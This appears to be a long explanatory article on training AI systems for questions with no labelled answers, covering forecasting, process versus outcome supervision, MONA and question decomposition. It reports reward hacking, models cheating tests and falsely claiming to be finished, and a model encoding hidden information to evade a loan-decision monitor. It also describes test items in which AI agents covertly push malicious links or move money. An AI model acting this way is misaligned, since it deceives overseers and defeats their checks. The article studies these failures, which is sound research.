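# Training AI systems on new questions that have no labelled answers

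## Why some questions have no training data

In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Most current systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these numbers a little at a time to improve the outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, notes that recent gains have come less from making the networks bigger than from post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a very large body of text.

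Training an AI system to give better answers requires a standard for judging them. Anyone can supply one for whether a photograph contains a bus, but nobody can yet supply one for how a change in vaccine policy will affect public health by 2056. Long-range forecasts, choices between policies and open research problems are some of the questions people would most like help with, but they have few of the labelled answers that machine learning depends on.

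### Labels, rewards and verifiers

A label is the answer or score attached to a training example. Ground truth is the correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. If a doctor marks a harmless mole as cancerous, the label differs from the ground truth, but the model still learns from the label.

A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, learns from several sorts of label in turn. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual order. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word of existing text, so the text supplies the labels and nobody has to write them. Then people write good responses to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate these demonstrations. Good demonstrations are slow and expensive to write, and people often find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to write an ideal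 one. So annotators compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, is trained on their choices to give any answer a score. In the standard formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if A scores 2 higher.

The score then serves as a reward, a number that grades the model's output without showing it what it should have produced. Training on rewards is called reinforcement learning. Each complete attempt at a question is called a rollout, and a verifier is the program, person or other model that decides whether an attempt is acceptable. In one round of training, as *ReSyn* (2026) describes it, the model generates several candidate solutions to a question, the verifier returns 1 or 0 for each, and an update makes the rewarded solutions more likely and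 the others less likely. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trains a forecasting model with an update rule that subtracts the average reward across all attempts at the same question from each attempt's own reward. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail, every attempt counts zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

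*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where a program can verify answers: mathematics, code with tests, formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games with a winner. Even in such domains, building the verifier takes work. Each task for *UI-Mate* (2026), a model that operates software through its screen, needed a starting state, a finished state and a checking program that returns 0 on the start and 1 on the finish. Its developers automated this work because writing such tasks by hand is expensive.

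Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. The standard example is an incorrect program that passes a weak set of tests. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A milder form appears in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), where the reward gave partial credit for code that built but failed verification. The reward on training problems diverged from the reward on held-out problems, which may reflect ordinary overfitting as much as reward hacking. Either way, the rising reward was weak evidence that the model had got better at verification.

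### Five ways a label can be missing

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train on. It names five properties that help: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Questions lack labels for quite different reasons, and these properties can serve as a checklist for identifying them.

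**The answer comes too late.** Nobody can score a thirty-year forecast until thirty years have passed. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes about the closest anyone has come to scoring forecasts that long. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The full set, 42 nuclear questions and 40 border questions, could not be scored until 2022. After 25 years, five of the 42 nuclear outcomes had happened, and they involved only three countries because Pakistan and North Korea each appeared in both rounds. Another question, on whether nuclear weapons would be used within a hundred years, resolves in 2097. Many older forecasts can never be scored.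 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that historical long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to judge. It also noted that a quantity measured reliably today may no longer be measured reliably when the forecast comes due.

**The answer costs too much.** Médecins Sans Frontières ran the TB-PRACTECAL trial to test a six-month course of four drugs against the standard treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis. The new course did better, with 88% of patients having a favourable outcome, against 59% on the standard treatment. The organisation enrolled 552 patients in three countries and spent €33.9 million over ten years, including planning, according to *Cost analysis of the TB-PRACTECAL clinical trial on novel tuberculosis treatment regimens* (Gotham, Martin and colleagues, 2025). Earlier estimates for comparable drug trials range from $7 million to $221 million each. Such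 a trial would provide hundreds of labels for a model that predicts how individual patients fare, but a handful at best for a model that predicts which regimen wins. Turtel and colleagues trained on 5,120 resolved questions, and that many trials at TB-PRACTECAL's price would cost about €174 billion.

**The answer is unknown but checkable.** An open theorem has no known proof, but a proof-checking program can check any fully formal proof a model proposes. Wei's example is a packing puzzle: find the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side one. We can measure a new arrangement and see whether it beats the record without knowing the best one. This is the mildest kind of shortage because a verifier can replace the missing label. Training can still be hard to start, because the model learns nothing if every rollout fails and all the rewards are zero, as the arithmetic above shows.

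**Experts cannot reliably recognise the answer.** Specialists judge daily which of two research programmes will succeed, or whether an experiment supports a conclusion, and they can share the same mistake for decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. If someone had trained a model in 1880 on the approval of leading physicists, the labels would have been plentiful and consistent, but the model would have been rewarded for building on a false theory.

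**There is no agreed answer.** People who know all the same facts disagree about how a health service should weigh a year of life for a child against a year for someone of eighty. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next, but the standard reward model gives each answer a single score. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one response and 40% the other. The formula above then fits a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. It would fit the same gap if all the annotators agreed on the better response but chose the other by mistake 40% of the time, so the scores don't distinguish disagreement from error. More annotators would make the 60% estimate more precise but wouldn't resolve the disagreement about values.

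### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and hard-to-supervise tasks

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, draw a related distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. They take the terms from alignment researcher Jan Leike's essay "Crisp and fuzzy tasks", published in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, in November 2024. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, so reasonable experts may differ, as they do over the implications of a research paper.

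Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria for a right answer, but people can still label some of them well. Nobody can write down exactly what makes something look like a bus, for example, yet people can spot one in a picture. Bowkis and colleagues put much ordinary writing in the same group, and think this explains why models already write well. Good labels are harder to get for what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Random mistakes average out over enough labels, but mistakes that labellers share remain, and a model can learn them.

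Training on approval can also make the remaining errors harder to find. If, for example, reviewers catch 90% of a model's arithmetic slips but only 10% of its bad assumptions, and its drafts contain a hundred of each, then ten slips and ninety bad assumptions remain after review. The hard-to-see errors have gone from half of the total to 90%. Reinforcement learning repeats this filtering, and it changes the model as well as the drafts. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to concentrate where reviewers are least likely to look. So far the known cases are fairly easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes more ordinary cases in which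 models oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to be done, mostly on larger and harder tasks.

Science does correct its mistakes. Physicists abandoned the aether after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that correction works best where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields like psychology. Correction also takes time, and the labels are wrong until it happens.

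The two classifications overlap. "Will North Korea test a nuclear weapon by 2022?" is a crisp question, and in 2022 everyone agreed on the answer. But a supervisor who had to grade the forecast on the spot in 1997 could only ask whether the reasoning looked sound, which is a fuzzy judgement and quite possibly a hard-to-supervise one. When an answer arrives late or is too expensive to obtain, training slows down and the supervisor has to judge an argument instead of checking a fact.

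### Why waiting does not help

The answers to questions about the future arrive eventually, and waiting to collect them works well when the questions are short-range. Turtel and colleagues built their training set from forecasts dated between July 2024 and January 2025, with horizons of days to several weeks, and used the outcomes as labels. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to what happened. A forecast of 90% for an event that occurs scores about −0.11, and a forecast of 10% scores −2.30.

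If a developer writes 5,000 questions in December 2026, each about the state of the world in December 2036, it will have no labels for ten years, and then all 5,000 will arrive at once. Over the same decade, a developer working with three-week questions could ask, score and correct about 170 times in succession.

Once the labels arrive, developers still have to choose which model to train on them. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines three dates that matter for this choice: the question date, the resolution date, when the outcome becomes known, and the knowledge cutoff, when the model's training text ends. The period a model has to predict runs from the question date or the cutoff, whichever is later, to the resolution date. For a question asked at the end of 2026 and resolved at the end of 2036, a 2026 model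 has to predict the full ten years, but it will be obsolete by the time the label arrives. A model with a cutoff of June 2036 has already learned about nine and a half of those years, so training it on the question only gives it practice at six-month forecasting. Withholding recent documents from this model doesn't help, because the knowledge is already in its parameters.

The world also changes while people wait for labels. Labels that arrive in 2036 describe 2026 to 2036, but by then people want forecasts for 2046. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained on economic indicators from a boom may do badly in a downturn. They also point out that rare events provide few examples. The United States elects a president every four years, so a decade includes only two or three elections.

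A developer could try ten-year questions that somebody could have asked in 2016, but a current model has read how those questions came out. Its apparent foresight may be memorised hindsight, as Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) put it in *A Language Model from 1913*. Their remedy is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date, but the resulting model is weaker. Theirs learned from 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) printed up to 1913 and gets 43% on a set of easy multiple-choice science questions, where a modern model not much more than half its size gets 77%. A larger model from another group, with a cutoff of 1930, correctly identifies the American president of 1936, so some later information had leaked into its training data. Models with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024 also exist, mostly for research in finance, and the largest has 4 billion parameters. Old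 questions can probably teach a small, dated model something about long horizons, but they can't easily teach a current model, which is the one people would want to use for forecasting.

When outcomes are unavailable, developers have to train on something else. A judge can mark each step of the work for soundness, as the research lab Ought recommended for long-horizon tasks, where it considered outcome data "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather. People or models can answer smaller questions and combine the results into an answer to the large one. Developers can train on questions that do have known answers and hope that the skill carries over. They can also have the model attempt a question several times and treat its most common answer as correct. Or a judge, human or machine, can score each answer against written criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) examines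 this last method by comparing a cheap machine judge with a stronger one. Its caution that agreement with a better judge does not establish that an answer is true also applies to the other substitutes.

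## The case for supervising steps instead of results

Outcome supervision trains a system on whether its final result is good. Process supervision trains it on whether each step of the work is sound, judged without waiting for the result. In April 2022 Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made the case for process supervision in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. They said that almost none of it was new, and credited the researchers Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato with most of what was. Their argument about questions without labels has three premises:

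1. For long-horizon questions, data on outcomes is scarce or impossible to get.
2. Without outcomes, the main way to judge a piece of work is to ask whether it has the right structure, meaning whether these were the right things to do in the right order.
3. People can supply that judgement if someone first reduces the task to short steps, each meaningful on its own, that a person can demonstrate or grade.

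If all three hold, developers who want help with such questions should train on the steps. Stuhlmüller and Byun illustrate splitting a question into steps with the example of a person wondering whether to take iron supplements. That person can't check a bare "yes", but they can check whether the question specifies a kind of iron and a hoped-for benefit, and whether the search terms fit the question. For each study, they can check whether the participants resemble them, whether it was a randomised trial and whether the risk of bias is acceptably low. The studies that pass go into a summary. If none pass, the person broadens the question and searches again. The system could plan these steps itself, because splitting a question is also a short task that people can grade.

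### A spectrum of systems

Most real systems mix the two kinds of supervision. Ought gives the example of a program that advises a company on trades, product launches and hiring. In the purely outcome-based version, developers train a single neural network on business returns, and it learns to make choices that look good in hindsight. It follows the design of MuZero, a DeepMind program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human data or hard-coded rules. One part of MuZero predicts the state that follows a move, but training adjusts all the parts together to raise the reward, so the predicted states need not match anything a person would recognise.

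In the purely process-based version, the adviser imitates choices that look good to a human supervisor before the results are known. The supervisor has AI tools for examining each choice in advance. An intermediate version proposes actions in the same way, but when several look equally good, it uses an opaque predictor of long-term returns to pick among them.

Outcome training can reward a bad decision that turned out well by luck. Suppose the company bets its reserves on one product and the product happens to sell. Outcome training rewards the bet, whereas a supervisor grading it in advance would have given it a low grade regardless of how the product later sold.

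### Trusting a plan that nobody has tried

People already rely on structure when they can't check results. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Nobody had flown one before, but engineers and astronomers expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them. The telescope had been in space for under four months when their essay came out, and it returned its first full-colour images that July. Archaeologists are in a harder position because they can never look up the true age of the earliest stone tools, which they date from the magnetic polarity preserved in the surrounding sediment.

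The telescope example makes the case for supervising steps look slightly stronger than it is. The engineers had spent years testing parts on the ground, so they had plenty of outcome data about the steps, though none about the whole. In a thirty-year forecast of a vaccine policy, some steps have been tested in this way, such as finding past vaccination rates. Nobody has ever tested others, such as guessing how public trust will respond to a technology that doesn't exist yet.

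Good steps also have to lead to a good answer. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the exact condition under which training on total step scores is sure to preserve the best final outcome. Of the actions a model could take next, every one with the highest expected total score from there to the end of the task must also be one that leads to the best outcome. If a thorough-looking literature search earns 0.9 in total, and a phone call that would settle the question earns 0.6, the model learns to search. Checking the condition requires outcomes, so on a question with few labels people have to argue that it holds.

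### Usefulness and safety

Stuhlmüller and Byun make two independent claims for process supervision. The claim about usefulness, which they call "differential capabilities", is that the choice of training method affects which abilities AI gains first. Feedback on outcomes is easy to get for keeping people watching videos, persuading them in short conversations, designing toxic molecules and predicting what will happen in the next half hour. It is scarce for policy, planning and long-range forecasting. If developers can train only on outcomes, AI will get better at persuasion sooner than at the kind of reasoning people need to manage its effects.

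When Ought presented its plans on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked whether better planning tools would also help careless companies and armies, and speed up AI research in general. Ought replied that the tools would help careless people notice more unintended consequences, and that a tool good enough to accelerate AI research would help safety research too. These replies show at most that good and bad uses would grow together, not that good uses would grow faster. Ought also promised to favour safety researchers as users, but admitted that it wasn't yet doing this very well.

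The forecast about which tasks would lag was partly wrong. Ought listed theoretical research among the tasks without outcomes, but Elicit, the company that grew out of Ought, says AI models now "solve formidable mathematical problems". Programs can check proofs, which seems to matter more than how long the work takes.

The safety claim is that a system can't game an outcome measure it isn't trained on. People can't write down an objective such as avoiding every side effect they would dislike if they understood it, so developers use proxies that measure whether things seem good. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect a capable enough system to raise its score in whatever way is easiest, including by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. A system might avoid this if people understand the role of each of its parts.

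This kind of safety requires more of developers than usefulness does. A company could teach its adviser good research habits step by step and then tune the whole program on profit. The program would keep much of its usefulness, but it would again be trained on a measure it can game.

Leaving outcomes out doesn't end gaming either, because a model can also learn to game a grader's approval of its steps. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on both its prediction accuracy and the scores another model, GPT-4o-mini, gave its reasoning. Qwen3-8B often wrote informal, self-questioning passages that read like someone thinking out loud. The judge may have been rewarding the style of careful reasoning without checking whether the claims were true. This was an impression from reading the outputs of one small model under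 one fairly weak judge, but it is what we would expect if approval can be gamed.

### End-to-end training has usually won

Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that the history of AI counts against their approach. Vision and language programs used to be built from hand-designed stages. They were replaced by networks trained end to end, which means every part is adjusted to improve the final result. The structured programs now perform much worse, and nobody knows how to make them competitive on standard tests. The two also concede that developers can almost always improve a structured system's score on any one metric by training all its parts together, but the parts then lose their separate meanings.

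The Ought essay argues that this pressure needs a metric and weakens as process-based systems improve. It also imagines such a system defending its own structure, with one component proposing a change to raise a score and another rejecting it because it would blur what each part is for. The essay admits that this is a narrow hope. A commenter asked why the people running the system would keep such a rule if breaking it would raise the score. One reply was that a system tuned only for results may behave badly in unfamiliar conditions, which its owners would want to avoid for their own sake. The commenter thought modular systems were more likely to win on cost, since a company can train one general vision network and reuse it in many kinds of robot.

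The need for a metric doesn't by itself force developers to supervise steps. Readers can rate a finished forecast even if nobody knows whether it is true, and developers can train end to end on those ratings. The case for supervising steps also depends on people judging steps more reliably than finished reports. That is plausible, because checking whether a study was randomised is far easier than finding the one bad assumption in forty polished pages. But it is an empirical claim, which Ought later explored with questions about scientific papers.

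Another commenter on the Ought essay would use scarce human effort to specify outcomes better. A network's failures may be easier to predict than those of an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written lines, if developers know what the network was optimised for and in what environment. Developers can also search automatically for inputs that break the network. This is good advice when results come back within weeks, as they did for the forecasting model of Turtel and colleagues. But if a question is about 2056, developers must wait until then for the answer, however well they define success.

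### Byrnes's critique and the reply from MONA

The most detailed criticism comes from Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. He criticises a version he learned from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. In this version, the AI thinks, perhaps for hours, without a live internet connection or contact with people, and then proposes a step. An auditor grades a small sample of the proposals before anyone carries them out. Each grade changes only the thinking that led to that proposal.

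Byrnes imagines an AI asked to design a cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distances. It prints a series of sensible steps that look like a process, but each step is itself an outcome of hidden computation. He writes that developers can plan to grade the printouts, but can only hope that the printouts show everything relevant that the system is doing.

Byrnes leaves Ought's version aside because he thinks it depends on limiting the hidden computation within each step. That limit is the natural reply to his objection, since a system that can do little between printouts has little opportunity to scheme. Byrnes accepts this but doubts that such a system could do much useful work.

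His strongest objection is that a grader may be unable to judge how useful a step is. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to email a supplier and ask at what temperature its factory tempers the steel for its bolts. An auditor can see that the email is reasonable. But to train the AI well, she would have to recognise it as the one email among perhaps a million similar ones that moves the design forward, and she might have to redo much of the project to do that. Or suppose the AI asks to buy a $225 laser safety standard because it says it is unsure of a rule. The auditor can't tell whether it really is unsure. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a brilliant move, known as move 37, against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first took it for a blunder, so a grader judging it before seeing how the game went would have penalised it.

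Byrnes grants that the method solves a narrower problem. If training never rewards a system for what its actions later cause, the system can't gradually learn that a little unnoticed manipulation works. He also warns that he is assuming future AI that learns somewhat like a brain, and that his criticisms may not apply to language models.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested essentially the same idea in *MONA* (2025). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected to follow. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits the action with its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much it will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

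In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well, and then for code that passed. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both earn 1 for validity, and the code that follows earns 0.5 on thorough tests and 1 on trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so the model learns to write trivial tests, which lead to a total of 2 instead of 1.5. Under MONA, the reward for the tests excludes the reward for the later code. Both kinds of test therefore earn 1, and the model gains nothing by making its later work easy. A little approval for useful tests is then enough to make thorough ones score higher.

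Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output. It scored well on the measured reward but badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote much better code. Farquhar and colleagues got similar results with a model that hid applicants' nationality in coded text to get past a monitor on loan decisions, and with a simulated agent that blocked a camera to score twice. All three settings were small and artificial, and the two with language models had only two steps each.

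Ordinary training in these experiments also scored each step, so step scores alone don't provide the safety that Ought claimed for process supervision. A model trained to maximize its total score can use an early step to manipulate the score of a later one. MONA prevents this, but a model can still fool the overseer within a single step.

Farquhar and colleagues say that an overseer who lacks context can ask the agent to explain itself, or draw on prediction markets and even whole research projects before approving a step. Explanations, however, give the agent another way to mislead the overseer. They concede the point about move 37, that their agents won't learn strategies no overseer understands, including excellent ones. Because of this drawback, and because they considered present dangers small, they advised against training the systems of early 2025 this way. They agree with Byrnes that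 this kind of safety reduces performance, but they expect the tradeoff to be worthwhile for some much more capable systems.

### How the race turned out

In 2022 Stuhlmüller and Byun thought process-based systems were ahead, because most software used machine learning only for small, understandable jobs such as ranking search results. They left open which approach would win in the end, and hoped that impressive results from process feedback would sway researchers. One such result came in 2023, when OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that process supervision beat outcome supervision on mathematics. OpenAI added that process supervision directly trains a model to reason in ways people endorse.

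According to *Agentic In-Context Learning*, by October 2026 developers commonly used both process and outcome rewards to train agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many actions. Outcome training can also teach some of the skills that process supervision was meant to provide. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models rewarded only for their final verdict on a piece of work also got better at finding its first faulty step. On agents' work, accuracy at finding that step rose by 5.4 and 4.5 points for two models that reason at length before answering, and by 2.5 for one that doesn't. The gains were larger in mathematics, where judging an answer usually means checking each line. Agents often fail because they overlook evidence or never take a necessary action, and then there may be no faulty step to find. Policy analysis, where step-checking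 is most needed, probably fails in much the same way, so outcome training may teach that skill least well there.

Ought built its research assistant, Elicit, to show that the process-based approach could work. In 2022 Ought said Elicit would succeed if it greatly increased good reasoning in the world and was a scalable system supervised on process instead of outcomes. About 1,500 people used it each month. In September 2023 Ought sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, moved most of its staff there and expected to do little itself for some years (Ought, 2023). The new company raised $9 million and reported over 200,000 monthly users. By February 2025 it had more than 400,000 and had raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million. The company now advertises over 5 million researchers on its website, probably counting everyone who has ever used Elicit.

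Elicit's reports, launched in February 2025, still let users inspect and edit every intermediate stage. In December 2025 Elicit (2025) introduced an agent that turns a request into a program of steps and runs it, so the system now splits up the task itself, as Ought had suggested it might. But Elicit also compares other companies' general-purpose models, and that month it rated Claude Opus 4.5 best at extracting data and writing reports. Supervising steps now seems to affect how people run and inspect the system more than how developers trained the models inside it. This is some way from Ought's second test, and closer to the mixed systems in the middle of Ought's spectrum.

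Process has also become more important in testing. *BiomniBench*, a 2026 test of biomedical research agents, scores an agent's whole process because a correct final answer can come from memory or luck. Elicit's *BioDecisionBench*, from August 2026, has 40 tasks based on 26 cases of poor reasoning in drug development and grades both the research process and the answers. One task asks whether to fund a trial of giving cancer immunotherapy earlier in the day, and its scoring guide lists 31 risks and limitations that a good answer should identify. Elicit's agent found that the apparent benefit disappeared when the cut-off for "early" was moved from 3:48 to 3:18 p.m.

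Elicit scored 76.6%, against 68.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 66.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its agent drafts an answer, has a second model criticise the draft using guidance on common reasoning errors, and then revises it. In preliminary tests, the agent had no advantage without the criticism and revision. But the company developed both the guidance and the benchmark, so some of the lead may come from both reflecting the same idea of good reasoning. Three language models graded the quality of each answer's reasoning about the decision. It will take years to find out whether drug companies that follow the higher-scoring advice develop better medicines.

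## Breaking a question into parts that people can judge

People can only supervise steps that are small enough for them to judge. Decomposition means splitting a question into smaller questions whose answers combine into an answer to the whole. Developers can use the combined answers as training targets, but decomposition also works without training if a system splits the question when someone asks it.

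### One question, taken apart

Ought's example of iron supplements is easiest to follow with a particular person in mind. Suppose she is a 30-year-old runner who feels tired and has low iron stores but isn't anaemic. She could proceed like this:

1. She clarifies the question. She means iron tablets, she hopes to feel less tired, and she will take them if good trials show a noticeable improvement within three months.
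2. She searches for studies, using the question and related terms, and finds 40.
3. She asks three questions about each study, on its participants, its design and its risk of bias.
4. She combines the studies that pass into a summary that explains any disagreement between them.
5. If none passes, she relaxes the question, for instance from runners to all women with low iron stores, and searches again.

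The screening alone is 120 small questions. Most can be answered from one paper in a few minutes, and two people can answer them separately and compare notes. Clarifying, combining and relaxing are harder. When the runner relaxes her question, she gets more evidence about a slightly different question, and somebody has to judge how well results for other women apply to her.

Breaking a question into parts still leaves people with judgements to make. Bowkis and colleagues expect this in AI research too, where somebody would still have to decide how relevant each experiment is, and experts may disagree. They think splitting a question is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know whether this is true of the research questions that concern them most.

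### Refining the steps against known answers

Ought tried decomposition on questions about scientific papers. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a workflow for improving programs that call a language model many times. The developer starts with a simple split, such as finding the most relevant paragraph and then answering from it. The developer runs the program on questions with known answers, scores the results, and reads through a record of every call to find the step that failed. They then split that step further or otherwise improve it, and run the program again.

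One task was to say whether a medical trial used a placebo and, if so, to describe it. The simple program missed the placebo in 14 trials, each time because it picked an unhelpful paragraph. The developers changed it to ask about every paragraph and pool the answers. They also had it rank the paragraphs and write its description from several of the best. On papers held back for testing, correct descriptions rose from 25% to 65%. On a second task, reporting how well participants stuck to their treatment, accuracy rose from 53% to 70%. The developers then reused the steps from the second task on questions about language-processing papers, where accuracy rose from 38% to 69%.

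These are large gains, but the tests were small, with 20 placebo descriptions, 135 answers about treatment and 100 questions about language processing. The 53% is also a weak baseline, because the paper gave no information in 79 of the 135 cases, so a program that always replied "not mentioned" would have scored 59%. Some of the improvement came from showing the model examples of good answers rather than from decomposition. Without the examples, the model scored only 61% and 55% on the last two tasks.

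The placebo program also had a branch that copied how a person might reason. It listed the groups in the trial, checked whether any looked like a placebo group, and then checked whether participants could tell which group they were in. This branch contributed almost nothing, because whenever it found a likely placebo, it also concluded that participants might have been able to tell, so it returned "unclear". A simple keyword search detected placebos nearly as well as the full program (94% against 98%), though it could describe only 10% of them. The model of the time could read about 4,000 tokens at once, and Reppert and colleagues say their splits helped mostly by helping it make better use of long papers. Current models can read a whole paper at once, so this benefit has probably shrunk.

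The main difficulty in applying this method to questions without labels is that its developers always had the correct answers. Two hired workers wrote an answer to each question about the trials, and someone at Ought settled the final version, often after substantial changes. Without such answers, a developer can't tell which runs failed. Checking each step by itself may not reveal the failures either. When the simple program missed a placebo, it often reported correctly that the chosen paragraph didn't mention one. A supervisor would have had to read the rest of the paper to find the mistake.

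Developers can still refine the steps on old questions and reuse them on new ones. The language-processing result is modest evidence that this works, at least from one kind of question about papers to another. It is much weaker evidence that this works for questions such as how a vaccine policy will turn out by 2056.

### Sending the uncertain parts to people

Once a question is split into parts, a model can answer the easy parts and pass the rest to people. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and paid online workers. They assembled 1,886 questions with known answers from nine existing sets, covering specialist knowledge, fact-finding, reading long texts, and deciding whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. They left one set out of the comparison because the model already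 answered 98% of it correctly. On the 952 test questions from the other eight sets, the model scored 68.9%, and the majority vote of unaided workers scored 49.9%.

Xu and colleagues tried delegation only on the 191 questions where the model was least confident, and used 122 of them for the final test. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks on average, answered each subtask, and rated its confidence from 0 to 1. A worker saw the whole list, had to answer the one in five subtasks with confidence below 0.8, and could correct the others. GPT-5-mini then combined everything into a final answer. The table shows how many questions each approach got right, with majority votes for the two that involved workers.

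| Kind of question | Test questions | Workers alone | Model alone | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding (FACTS Search) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Deception detection (three sets) | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
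| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

Compared with workers alone, delegation gained 10 percentage points on fact-finding (two extra questions), 25 on long stories (four) and 18 on the very hard questions (two). Workers contributed almost nothing to the gain on stories, because they received only about one subtask in 200, and the result only matched the model's own score. Fact-finding is the better example, because workers handled nearly half of the subtasks. A question such as who won the American presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born splits naturally into separate searches.

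The study's introduction gives the gain on deception detection as zero, but the detailed results are worse. Delegation got none of the 17 yes-or-no questions right, while workers alone got nine. Random guessing would average about half.

GPT-5-mini lost the original question when it split the task into subtasks. In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, but none on whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another case, an agent had secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini wrote 14 subtasks on matters such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered all of them confidently and sent none to a person.

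Similarly, on logic puzzles the model translated each character's statement into formal logic but left out the step of working out which statements could be true together. On some of the science questions, it answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence, sent nothing to a worker and still got the final answer wrong. Delegation relies on the model being less confident where it is more likely to be wrong, but on the deception questions its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

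Xu and colleagues suggest requiring every breakdown of a question to include the step that decides the answer. For a question about deception, one subtask could be to check whether the assistant's behaviour in each part of the conversation fits its stated goal. A person could also read the list of subtasks before anyone starts on them, and would probably notice if none of them addressed deception.

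Without the 17 deception questions, delegation got 36 of 105 right, workers alone got 34 and the model alone got 32. These differences are too small to show whether delegation helps, so the study is more informative about how splitting can fail. The 59 workers in this condition weren't subject experts, and experts might have done much better on the science questions.

Showing people the model's answers has a different weakness. People adopt good suggestions but may not get better at catching bad ones, which a supervisor needs to do. In another condition, workers saw the model's two most likely answers to the whole question, with explanations, and their individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points when the model was right but by only 5.3 points when the model was wrong, and the smaller gain could easily be chance.

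### How errors add up

Suppose an answer takes ten steps, a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and any error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A check that corrects four in five errors raises the accuracy of each step to 99% and that of the whole answer to about 90%. With fifty steps, the whole answer is right about 8% of the time without the check and about 60% with it.

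Some errors matter much more than others. The runner's conclusion will probably survive if she misjudges one of her 40 studies, but if she clarifies the question badly, all her later work will address the wrong question. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how AI agents make small early mistakes, such as leaving out a filter on a table of data, and carry them forward. The agents treat the table as correct in later steps, so the final result can be consistent throughout and still be wrong.

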